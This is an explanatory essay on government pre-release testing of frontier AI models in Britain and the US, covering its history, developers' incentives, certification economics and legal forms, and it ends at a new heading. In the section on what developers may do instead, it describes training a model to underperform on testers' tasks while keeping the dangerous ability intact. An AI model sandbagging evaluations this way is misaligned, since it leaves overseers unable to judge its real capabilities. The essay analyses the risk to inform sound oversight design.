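# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and what it gives developers reason to do

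## What government pre-release testing is and how it began

In government pre-release testing, a government body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can use it. The practice began in 2023, and official documents often call it "pre-deployment" testing or evaluation. The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department, which has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both depend mainly on the consent of the companies whose models they test.

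Those models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level keeps rising, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one today. Being general-purpose matters as much as being capable. The maker of a chess program can say in advance what it might do, because it only plays chess. A frontier model learns from an enormous body of text and code, and the same model can then draft a contract and find a flaw in a web server. Its developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, did not write those abilities in one by one and cannot find them by reading the code, so somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do.

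Developers can fix most faults after release, such as poor Portuguese translation, when users complain. But a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful both to the people who defend a hospital's network and to the people who want to break into it, and a public release makes it available to both at the same time. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. The case for testing before release is therefore fairly narrow. It applies to dangers that are serious, arrive fast and are hard to undo. Such testing does little to prevent slow harms such as lost jobs, which no laboratory test would reveal.

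### What the testers do

A developer that takes part signs an agreement with the government and gives testers access to a model before launch. The testers set the model tasks, record how well it does and share their findings with the developer, who decides whether to change anything. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US centre. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. A tester who only sees a model refuse a question about nerve agents cannot tell whether it knows the answer. For this reason, a capability test measures what the model can do regardless of its safeguards,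 while a separate safeguard test measures how well they hold when someone tries to get round them.

One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US centre and released in October 2026, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same synthesis procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale wanted to measure "uplift", the help a novice gets beyond what that person already knows. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. A higher score is not necessarily better, because the knowledge that helps a student may also help a poisoner. The more useful finding was that models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use,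 and the researchers found no sign that models refused more often where the risk was high and the benefit low.

Testers can run the same tests before or after a model's release. The only advantage of testing earlier is that the developer can act on the results before the public has the model. According to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that remained unreleased. That figure is not a count of pre-release tests, because the agreements also cover assessment after release. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had already released with open weights.

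### Audits, certificates, licences and red-teaming

People often describe this work in words borrowed from older kinds of oversight, and the borrowed words promise more than the testers deliver.

An audit checks a company's practices, such as whether it follows its own safety policy or controls who can copy its models, while a test examines the model itself. Audit and test results can differ, because how well a company is run doesn't determine how dangerous its model is.

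The trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI meant its evaluations to give early warning of potential harm, not to designate models "safe" or "unsafe". The institute did not set out to certify models, which would imply a standard written down in advance. It also planned to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and to publish only selected results. That may be sensible for testing, but it would suit certification poorly, because outsiders could not tell what a model had passed.

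Under a licensing system, a company that releases a product without permission breaks the law, as a drug company does if it sells a new medicine without approval. UK AISI has no comparable power over AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* states that UK AISI "is not a regulator and will not make government policy", and techUK reported that developers still decide whether to release their models.

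Government pre-release testing most closely resembles red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Developers do a good deal of red-teaming on their own models, and government testers use many of the same techniques. But unlike an employee who finds something alarming, government testers don't answer to a company with a launch date. They may also know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company cannot know.

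*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety regulation, in which US regulators crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. AI testers also run tests, but they have no binding standards behind them and often do not publish their results.

These distinctions are harder to apply when a test goes badly. Suppose a developer gives a government access to its new model under a voluntary agreement, and the testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network with very little help. If an official then phones the developer and asks it to delay the launch for a month, it is unclear whether the test has become a form of licensing.

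When a government asks a developer to delay a release, the developer can legally refuse and launch on the planned day. But the same government may be one of its large customers, and may be drafting the rules it will have to follow next year. A developer that expects to suffer for refusing will treat the request as an order, and an outsider who sees the launch delayed cannot tell which it was. The request is only advice if a company could refuse it without consequences. If refusing would lose the company contracts, the government has most of the power of a licensing authority without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. Developers have reason to dislike that arrangement, and so does anyone who wants the power to last, because it depends on the attitudes of particular officials.

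The same case makes it harder to distinguish testing from certification. If the official raises no further objection by the end of the month, the developer can truthfully announce that the government tested its model and did not object. Much of the public will take this to mean that the model is safe, even though nobody set a standard beforehand and "no objection" may mean only that the testers ran out of time. The other two distinctions still hold, because the testers examined the model rather than the company's practices and did not work for the company.

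### From voluntary promises to the 2026 order

Seven American developers made the first promises in July 2023, when they gave the Biden White House a set of voluntary commitments that included internal and external testing before release. The British government already had a small taskforce on the subject, with an initial budget of £100 million, and on 26 October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published that November by the science and technology department (DSIT), described the release of ChatGPT, which had surprised ministers, as "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

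The institute was founded to help the government avoid surprise, which requires seeing new models early but doesn't require anyone to change them. It could therefore fully achieve that aim without making any model safer.

The UK AI Safety Institute opened at a summit at Bletchley Park, north of London, at the start of November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI safety there, and a smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading developers to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The UK government counted nine companies that agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The US founded its own AI Safety Institute within NIST in the same few days, following an executive order by President Biden.

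Summit promises alone did not give the government institutes access to models. The UK institute had about two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), but that April Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. The US institute reached its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to reduce the risks together, according to NIST's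 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies. Britain did so first, in February, when technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed its body the AI Security Institute and linked its work to threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Observers took this as a sign that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science and technology department and moved the institute to the centre of government.

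On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation for too long. CAISI went on evaluating models, as Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, although many had expected testing to give way to promotion of the industry. Its mandate did change, though. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also evaluates the systems of US adversaries and guards against "burdensome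 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the centre whose previous director had reportedly lost the job after four days, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued under updated terms. Five of the leading American developers were now taking part.

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order provides for about a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Its section on frontier models gives the lead to the Treasury, the War Department through the National Security Agency,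 and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. It does not give a lead role to the Commerce Department, which houses the existing testers.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI took its latest name, CAISSI, in early October, and the name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and as of early November it had no permanent leader, ABC News reported.

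In three years, governments have gone from having almost no testers to having agreements with most of the leading American developers. It is much harder to say whether this has made the models safer. There are signs that testing can matter. UK AISI has reported finding serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. But a developer also gains status as soon as it signs, whatever the tests find, because it can tell customers and legislators that the government tests its models. For that status to depend on the results, outsiders would have to learn what the tests found. ABC News reported in the same article that the US centre had stopped publishing its research.

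A programme that offers only status for joining gives developers a reason to sign up but no further reason to fix anything. Does government testing change what developers do, or mainly how others see them?

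## Setting the aim: how a test can change what a developer does

A government can set up a testing programme to keep itself informed, as Britain did, or to get developers to build safer models. The second aim is harder, because officials have to explain why an examination by a small government team would change what a company does.

A test can affect a developer in four ways. The most obvious is that the testers can tell the developer about a flaw it did not know about. A company that learns its model would help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen does not have to be threatened into fixing it, because the company does not want that either. The biological weakness that UK AISI reported, and that the developer fixed before launch, fits this pattern. But a developer will act on the information only as far as it cares about the flaw. If the fix is expensive and the harm would fall on strangers,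 such as a hospital whose network is hacked, the company may launch anyway. The information also comes too late to do much for the work done before the test, though it can help the developer improve the model being tested. A developer may even do less of that earlier work if it expects the government to look for flaws for free.

A bad result can also hurt the developer directly, by delaying a launch or losing it a government contract. A developer can gain or lose status for results, since customers and legislators may think better of it if its model did well and worse if its model did badly. Finally, a developer has status for joining from the day it signs.

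### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is about to hand a new model to government testers and suspects that its safeguards against misuse are weak. A proper fix would cost $20m and would cut the chance that the testers find a serious flaw from 50% to 10%. A finding would delay the launch by 30 days, and each day would cost the developer $10m in lost business, for a total of $300m. By making a finding 40 percentage points less likely, the fix would save the developer an expected $120m (40% of $300m), so it is clearly worth the $20m.

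Now suppose the testers only send a private memo. The developer spends $5m answering it and launches on schedule. The fix still costs $20m but now saves an expected $2m, so the developer leaves the flaw alone, even though the testers may be just as skilled and the flaw just as dangerous. With these figures, the fix is worth its cost only if a finding would cost the developer more than $50m, which is equivalent to five days of delay.

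Put generally, a fix is worth making when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of a finding without the fix, p₁ is the chance with it, L is what a finding costs the developer and c is the price of the fix. Anything the developer gains or loses regardless of what the testers find has no place in the formula, because it is the same with the fix as without it.

The status a company gets for joining is a gain of that kind. If taking part improves its reputation by $100m, it gets the $100m with or without the fix, so the gain doesn't affect its choice. If the company loses that status when the testers find a flaw, the fix saves it $40m more. Even where the testers only send a memo, a finding then costs $105m instead of $5m, and the $20m fix saves $42m, which is enough to change the outcome.

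Costs that don't depend on the test result drop out of the formula in the same way. A government might make every developer wait 30 days for testing. The wait would cost this developer $300m, but a developer with a safe model would wait just as long, so the rule gives nobody a reason to make the fix. Only extra days of waiting after a bad result would give developers that reason.

### The decision to join

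Where testing is voluntary, a programme has to attract developers before it can influence them. In a strict programme, where a finding costs the developer $300m, the developer does best to make the fix. The fix costs $20m and leaves a 10% chance of losing $300m, for an expected total of $50m, so the developer will stay out unless joining brings in more than that. In a lenient programme, where a finding costs $5m, the developer does best to skip the fix and accept a 50% chance of losing $5m, for an expected cost of $2.5m. Almost any benefit from joining would cover that, so every developer joins without making the fix.

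| What a finding costs the developer | Expected cost without the fix | Expected cost with the fix | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m (strict) | $150m | $50m | Make the fix |
| $5m (lenient) | $2.5m | $20.5m | Skip the fix |
| $5m and $100m of status (lenient, with status for results) | $52.5m | $30.5m | Make the fix |

A long list of participants is therefore poor evidence that a programme works, and may even suggest that joining requires very little of them.

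The status a developer gains by joining is worth $100m, which more than covers the $50m cost of the strict programme, so it gives the developer a reason to join. Once the developer has joined, the $300m penalty, rather than the status, gives it a reason to make the fix. But the developer's net gain is $50m under the strict programme and $97.5m under the lenient one. If it has any say in the terms, it will ask for lenient ones, and a testing body that fears losing access may agree.

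A strict programme may also attract the wrong developers. Suppose a second company's model has the same weakness but would cost $200m to repair. If the company joined, its cheapest course would be to skip the repair and accept a 50% chance of losing $300m, an expected loss of $150m. It would not join for status worth $100m. The programme would then test only the developer that can easily make its model safe.

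Real companies do not think only about money, and nobody inside one knows the odds of a finding this precisely. Engineers and executives may also want a safe model for its own sake, but they would want that without a government test, so that motive is not an effect of testing.

### Why silence should look bad, and often does not

Test results may not automatically affect developers' status, even if developers with good results announce them and everyone assumes the rest did badly.

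Economists have a well-known argument for this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He may as well tell the whole truth, even if he has no competitors and a poor product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The salesman discloses everything, because the customer assumes that anything left out is bad.

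A government could test frontier models, give each developer a result that anyone could check, and leave the rest to the market if disclosure cost almost nothing, as Grossman assumed. His counter-example was a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by putting the patient through four years of medical school. The results of a biosecurity test are much closer to the doctor's case than to a box of apples, which anyone can inspect.

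Milgrom's argument also holds only if customers can tell when a salesman is withholding information. A developer's customers often do not know which tests the government ran or whether it finished them, so they may be unable to tell a company with a bad result from one with no result. If secrecy rules stop every developer from publishing results, customers cannot infer anything from a developer's silence.

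Milgrom considered a salesman who has many pieces of data and a customer who has time for only a few, and found that the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The customer assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one he has seen, so he is not exactly fooled, but he still learns less than he would from the full set. A developer that has 40 test results and describes five in its launch announcement is in much the same position as the salesman.

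Grossman thought a warranty could replace disclosure where disclosure is too costly. A seller who promises to cover the buyer's whole loss has no reason to hide a defect, and buyers can be suspicious of any seller who offers less. This might work for an AI product that loses a customer's files, but it works badly for the dangers that justify testing before release, because the people harmed may not have bought the product and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

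### What a certifier has reason to reveal

People can also draw conclusions from a developer's decision to stay out of a programme. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argued that when sellers pay for their own certification, a buyer who sees no certificate suspects that the seller has something to hide. Five leading American developers now have agreements with the US centre, so a sixth that refused might well attract suspicion.

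That suspicion can lead sellers to pay for a worthless certificate. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes a market in which a certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst product, so all but the very worst sellers buy it. The certifier can charge as much as an average product earns. In the paper's numerical example, the fee is 0.25, which is also what a seller would earn if no certifier existed. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, which only gives sellers status for joining, and the sellers' revenue goes to the certifier.

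A certifier that does examine products may still reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier without competitors can maximize its profit by revealing only whether a product clears a minimal standard, and can keep a large share of the gains from trade. Government testers are publicly funded, so this profit motive does not apply to them. But they need access, which developers can withhold under a voluntary agreement, and this may give testers a different reason to keep results vague. Appliance labels show a similar pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a study of why certifiers give rough marks, points out that America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. A rough mark is less embarrassing for a mediocre product, so its maker has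 less reason to avoid certification.

Lizzeri took the quality of each product as given, whereas a government wants developers to improve theirs. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose their quality and found that a certifier gave them more reason to supply good products, though less than they would have if buyers knew everything. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, explain why in a form close to the worked example. A producer's incentive to invest depends on the difference between what it earns from a good product and from a bad one. If a good product sells for v, a bad one for nothing, and the certifier charges a fee f that only producers of good products choose to pay, the producer invests until a little more effort costs as much as v − f. The fee reduces the difference in earnings,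 so the producer invests less than it would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

Pollrich and Wagner also analysed a drawback of a wide gap. The more a good result is worth, the more a producer with a bad product would pay to corrupt the certifier. They found that a certifier with only a moderate stake in its future reputation may be able to stay honest only by issuing less precise results. Developers seem unlikely to bribe government scientists, but they might well put pressure on them. In the invented example, a developer whose model has just failed the strict test would gain $300m by getting the testers to change their minds, compared with $5m under the lenient test. If officials make a finding more expensive for developers, they should expect more lobbying over what counts as a finding.

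Theory gives one reason to prefer a public tester. Celik and Strausz distinguish between revealing what a seller already knows and producing information that nobody has yet. In their model, a profit-seeking monopoly tester reveals as much as it can of what sellers know but holds back on producing new information, because producing more would mean leaving the better sellers a larger share of the proceeds. New information matters most for frontier models, since developers do not know everything their models can do. A government that does not charge for its tests does not have this reason to hold back.

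### The Gujarat experiment

All of this describes what rational sellers would do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports how factory owners behaved in a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid, so plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

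The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

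The old system was close to useless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than better auditors.

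Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

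The regulator's own files suggest why. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. A moderately dirty plant under the new system could expect an honest report but had little to fear from it, so it carried on polluting. In the terms of the worked example, honest auditors made a finding more likely, but plants responded only where a finding had serious consequences.

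The same researchers also tried more frequent inspections. According to the grant report reproduced by Grantome, compliance improved only modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began to require random assignment of auditors, though the state did not adopt the whole audit reform straight away, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

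The experiment is a limited guide to AI testing. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once and could not say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began. Government testers do not take money from the developers they test, so they lack the auditors' main motive to lie. But Gujarat's regulator had numerical limits to enforce and could cut off a factory's power. Most government AI testers have nothing comparable, so the inaction of the moderately dirty plants is the more worrying precedent.

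### What developers may do instead

If a finding is costly, a developer has reason to choose the cheapest way of making one less likely, which may not be to fix the model. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $5m training its model to do badly on the kinds of task that testers set, while leaving the underlying ability intact. If this also cut the chance of a finding to 10%, the developer's expected cost under the strict programme would be $35m, against $50m for the real repair. The penalty would then give the developer reason to improve the test result while leaving the model just as dangerous.

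Keeping the test questions secret is the usual defence. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this on a computer with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and a growing set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. The simulated developers learned from their scores what each benchmark rewarded and shifted their budgets accordingly. When the simulated evaluator kept its questions and their weighting private, scores moved closer to customers' real satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation can only suggest what to look for, and it concerned customer satisfaction rather than dangerous abilities, but it suggests that secrecy won't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

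Developers can also influence when they are tested. In Gujarat, auditors and plants fixed audit dates in advance, so a plant could run its filters or turn down its boiler on the day. A developer might launch a model just before the testers are ready, or describe a new model as a minor update to one the testers have already seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have substantial influence over the timing and scope of outside assessments that use confidential information. It also warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Unannounced tests after release would discourage some of these tactics, much as the repeat visits did in Gujarat.

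Some developers may avoid the tests altogether. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat study filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among them. Other developers may examine their own models less closely if they would have to hand over whatever they found. A test tied to public release also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and Brundage and colleagues point out that such a model can still cause harm.

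### The case for useful incentives and the case for mere status

People who expect testing to improve developers' conduct rely on several premises, some much safer than others. The safest is that outsiders can find things that a developer missed or would not have disclosed. Brundage and colleagues support this premise with the poor record of other industries that assessed themselves, and Gujarat is a very clear example.

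They also need the result to reach somebody whose opinion matters to the developer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers can align companies' incentives with safety through transparency and independent checks. But their argument starts from requirements to publish, so it gives much less support to a voluntary programme whose results stay between the testers and the company.

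Whoever learns the result must then act on it in a way that costs the developer money. To that end, Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into procurement rules and to require AI companies that sell to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that charged more after a bad report would do what the worked example calls for. But a procurement rule that requires only that a company has had an audit, whatever the result, would create another form of status for joining, so the details of such rules deserve more attention than they usually get.

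The last premise, which seems to me the weakest part of the case, is that making the model safer is the easiest way to get a good result. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat did cut their pollution, but measuring waste water is much easier than measuring what harm someone might do with a frontier model.

The case for mere status starts with the claim that taking part is valuable in itself. Celik and Strausz argue that if outsiders think badly of anyone who stays away, companies will join even a programme that reveals nothing. They wrote about sellers in general, not AI, but developers can advertise government testing in the same way.

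The sceptic adds that the testing body has little reason to object. Lizzeri's monopolist reveals the minimum because that is most profitable, and a public body that depends on goodwill for access could end up doing the same. This premise is more doubtful, because government scientists have professional reputations to protect and their ministers would look foolish if a model they had let through caused a disaster. Brundage and colleagues favour outside scrutiny but think it could become a box-ticking exercise unless somebody checks the quality of the auditors' work.

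Finally, the sceptic has to claim that a bad result does the developer very little harm. That can't be quite right, because the government always learns the result, and a developer may depend on the government for contracts and favourable rules. It is hard for outsiders to judge how large the loss would be, and in the invented example the developer would leave the flaw in place if it expected to lose less than $50m.

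## Choosing the legal form: agreement, order or statute

A testing programme can rest on agreements between the government and developers, a president's order to federal agencies, or a statute. The legal form determines which developers have to take part and what officials may do to them, so it affects how much a bad finding harms a developer.

An agreement is the quickest form to set up because it needs only a willing developer and a competent tester. They can write terms to suit a new kind of model without waiting for legislators to understand it. But an agreement covers only the developers that sign. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can put new duties on a private company only where an existing statute gives the president that power. A statute usually takes years, and its definitions may be out of date before it takes effect. But it can bind every developer in the market,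 including those that would never have volunteered.

| Form | Time to set up | Developers covered | Power to compel | How a later government undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Weeks or months | Those that sign | Only what the developer agreed to | Renegotiates it or lets it lapse |
| Executive order | Days to sign, months to carry out | Volunteers, unless a statute allows more | Only what existing statutes allow | Signs another order |
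| Statute | Usually years | All that meet its definitions | Fines or a ban on release, if legislators include them | Wins a vote to repeal it |

An agreement can outlast an executive order even when it has much less legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel developers to report the results of their own safety tests on the largest models. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 survived, probably because both companies were content to continue and the new administration could change the terms without a public fight. An arrangement can survive in this way because it is useful to both sides, or because it requires very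 little of either.

### Testing by agreement in America and Britain

Developers that sign with the US centre give it access to new models before and after release, often with the safeguards reduced. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. In return, developers learn what the testers found. They also get a single office to deal with, because the commerce secretary had made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. That would be valuable to a company that expected several agencies to ask for its model separately. Four weeks after the agreements, however, the new executive order gave other departments the lead on testing for hacking ability.

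NIST announced the agreements but did not publish their text, so outsiders do not know how long before a launch a developer has to hand over its model, whether it may withhold one, or whether a bad result obliges it to do anything. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a bad result creates no obligation. The centre also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but outsiders cannot compare the old terms with the new.

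The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about tests and did not include every frontier developer. *"We hope to sign the agreement soon"* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta still had not signed as of 24 June 2026 and that the White House was urging it to submit its models. Officials can press a company that has not signed, but they have no agreement to enforce against it.

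UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, because no statute obliges them to give it a model. It has no statute of its own either, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament, just as they renamed it in 2025 and moved it to the centre of government in 2026. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but the Labour government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

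A developer has less reason to hide a weakness from a tester with no power to punish, and it may let that tester look at parts of a system that it would keep from a regulator. But this advantage applies only to flaws that the developer would want to fix anyway.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

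Clause 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the clause names no one from the Commerce Department among them. Because the tests concern only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

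Federal regulators normally publish a proposed standard and invite comments before adopting it. Because the criteria here are secret, they will not go through that process, and developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A foreign developer might hesitate to give its model to an American intelligence agency, and its own government might object.

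Clause 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release "to other trusted partners". It may also work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

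The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 August and to the public on 1 September. Government access could begin on 2 July at the earliest, about two months before the public launch. If the developer instead gave the banks the model on 31 August, access could begin no earlier than 1 August, a month before the launch. If it planned no release to partners, the clause would set no date. "Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the testers only a week would still be within the terms of the order.

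The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during this period, but the order leaves the details for later. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine those terms before joining, and noted that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies an advantage over their competitors. Clause 3(b) sets no consequences if the tests go badly.

Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or government clearance before a model's release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order.

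Under standard language in Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency could not sue on the basis of the order alone and would need a contract or some other law. The order also depends on money that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work, and warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

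Lawyers expect the framework to become less voluntary over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that when most companies join a voluntary scheme, it tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft, suggests that the classified tests may also influence later regulations or the rules for selling to government. Either development would give developers a stronger reason to join. They would have a reason to fix their models only if courts or buyers looked at the results, which is difficult when the tests are classified.

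### How 90 days became 30

The White House nearly issued a stricter version. Several companies had planned to send executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked parts of the text, Newsday reported. He worried that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns about its effect on the industry, NOTUS reported.

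The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order set the limit at 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the shorter period as the industry's latest victory against federal oversight.

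In May, 62 conservative charity executives, faith leaders, professors and policymakers wrote to the White House to support the planned order but asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Shortening the period made joining less burdensome. It did not directly weaken developers' incentive to fix flaws, because a wait that is the same for every developer gives none of them a reason to do so. But with a third of the time, testers are more likely to miss a serious weakness, and a developer that expects them to miss it has less reason to fix it.

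The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but did not explain how the government would measure models or report results, according to Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Officials arranged to discuss the framework with companies the next day. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lack of publication affects the choice of legal form as well as public trust, because Congress cannot easily turn a framework it has not seen into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made that argument for publication.

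### Public pledges

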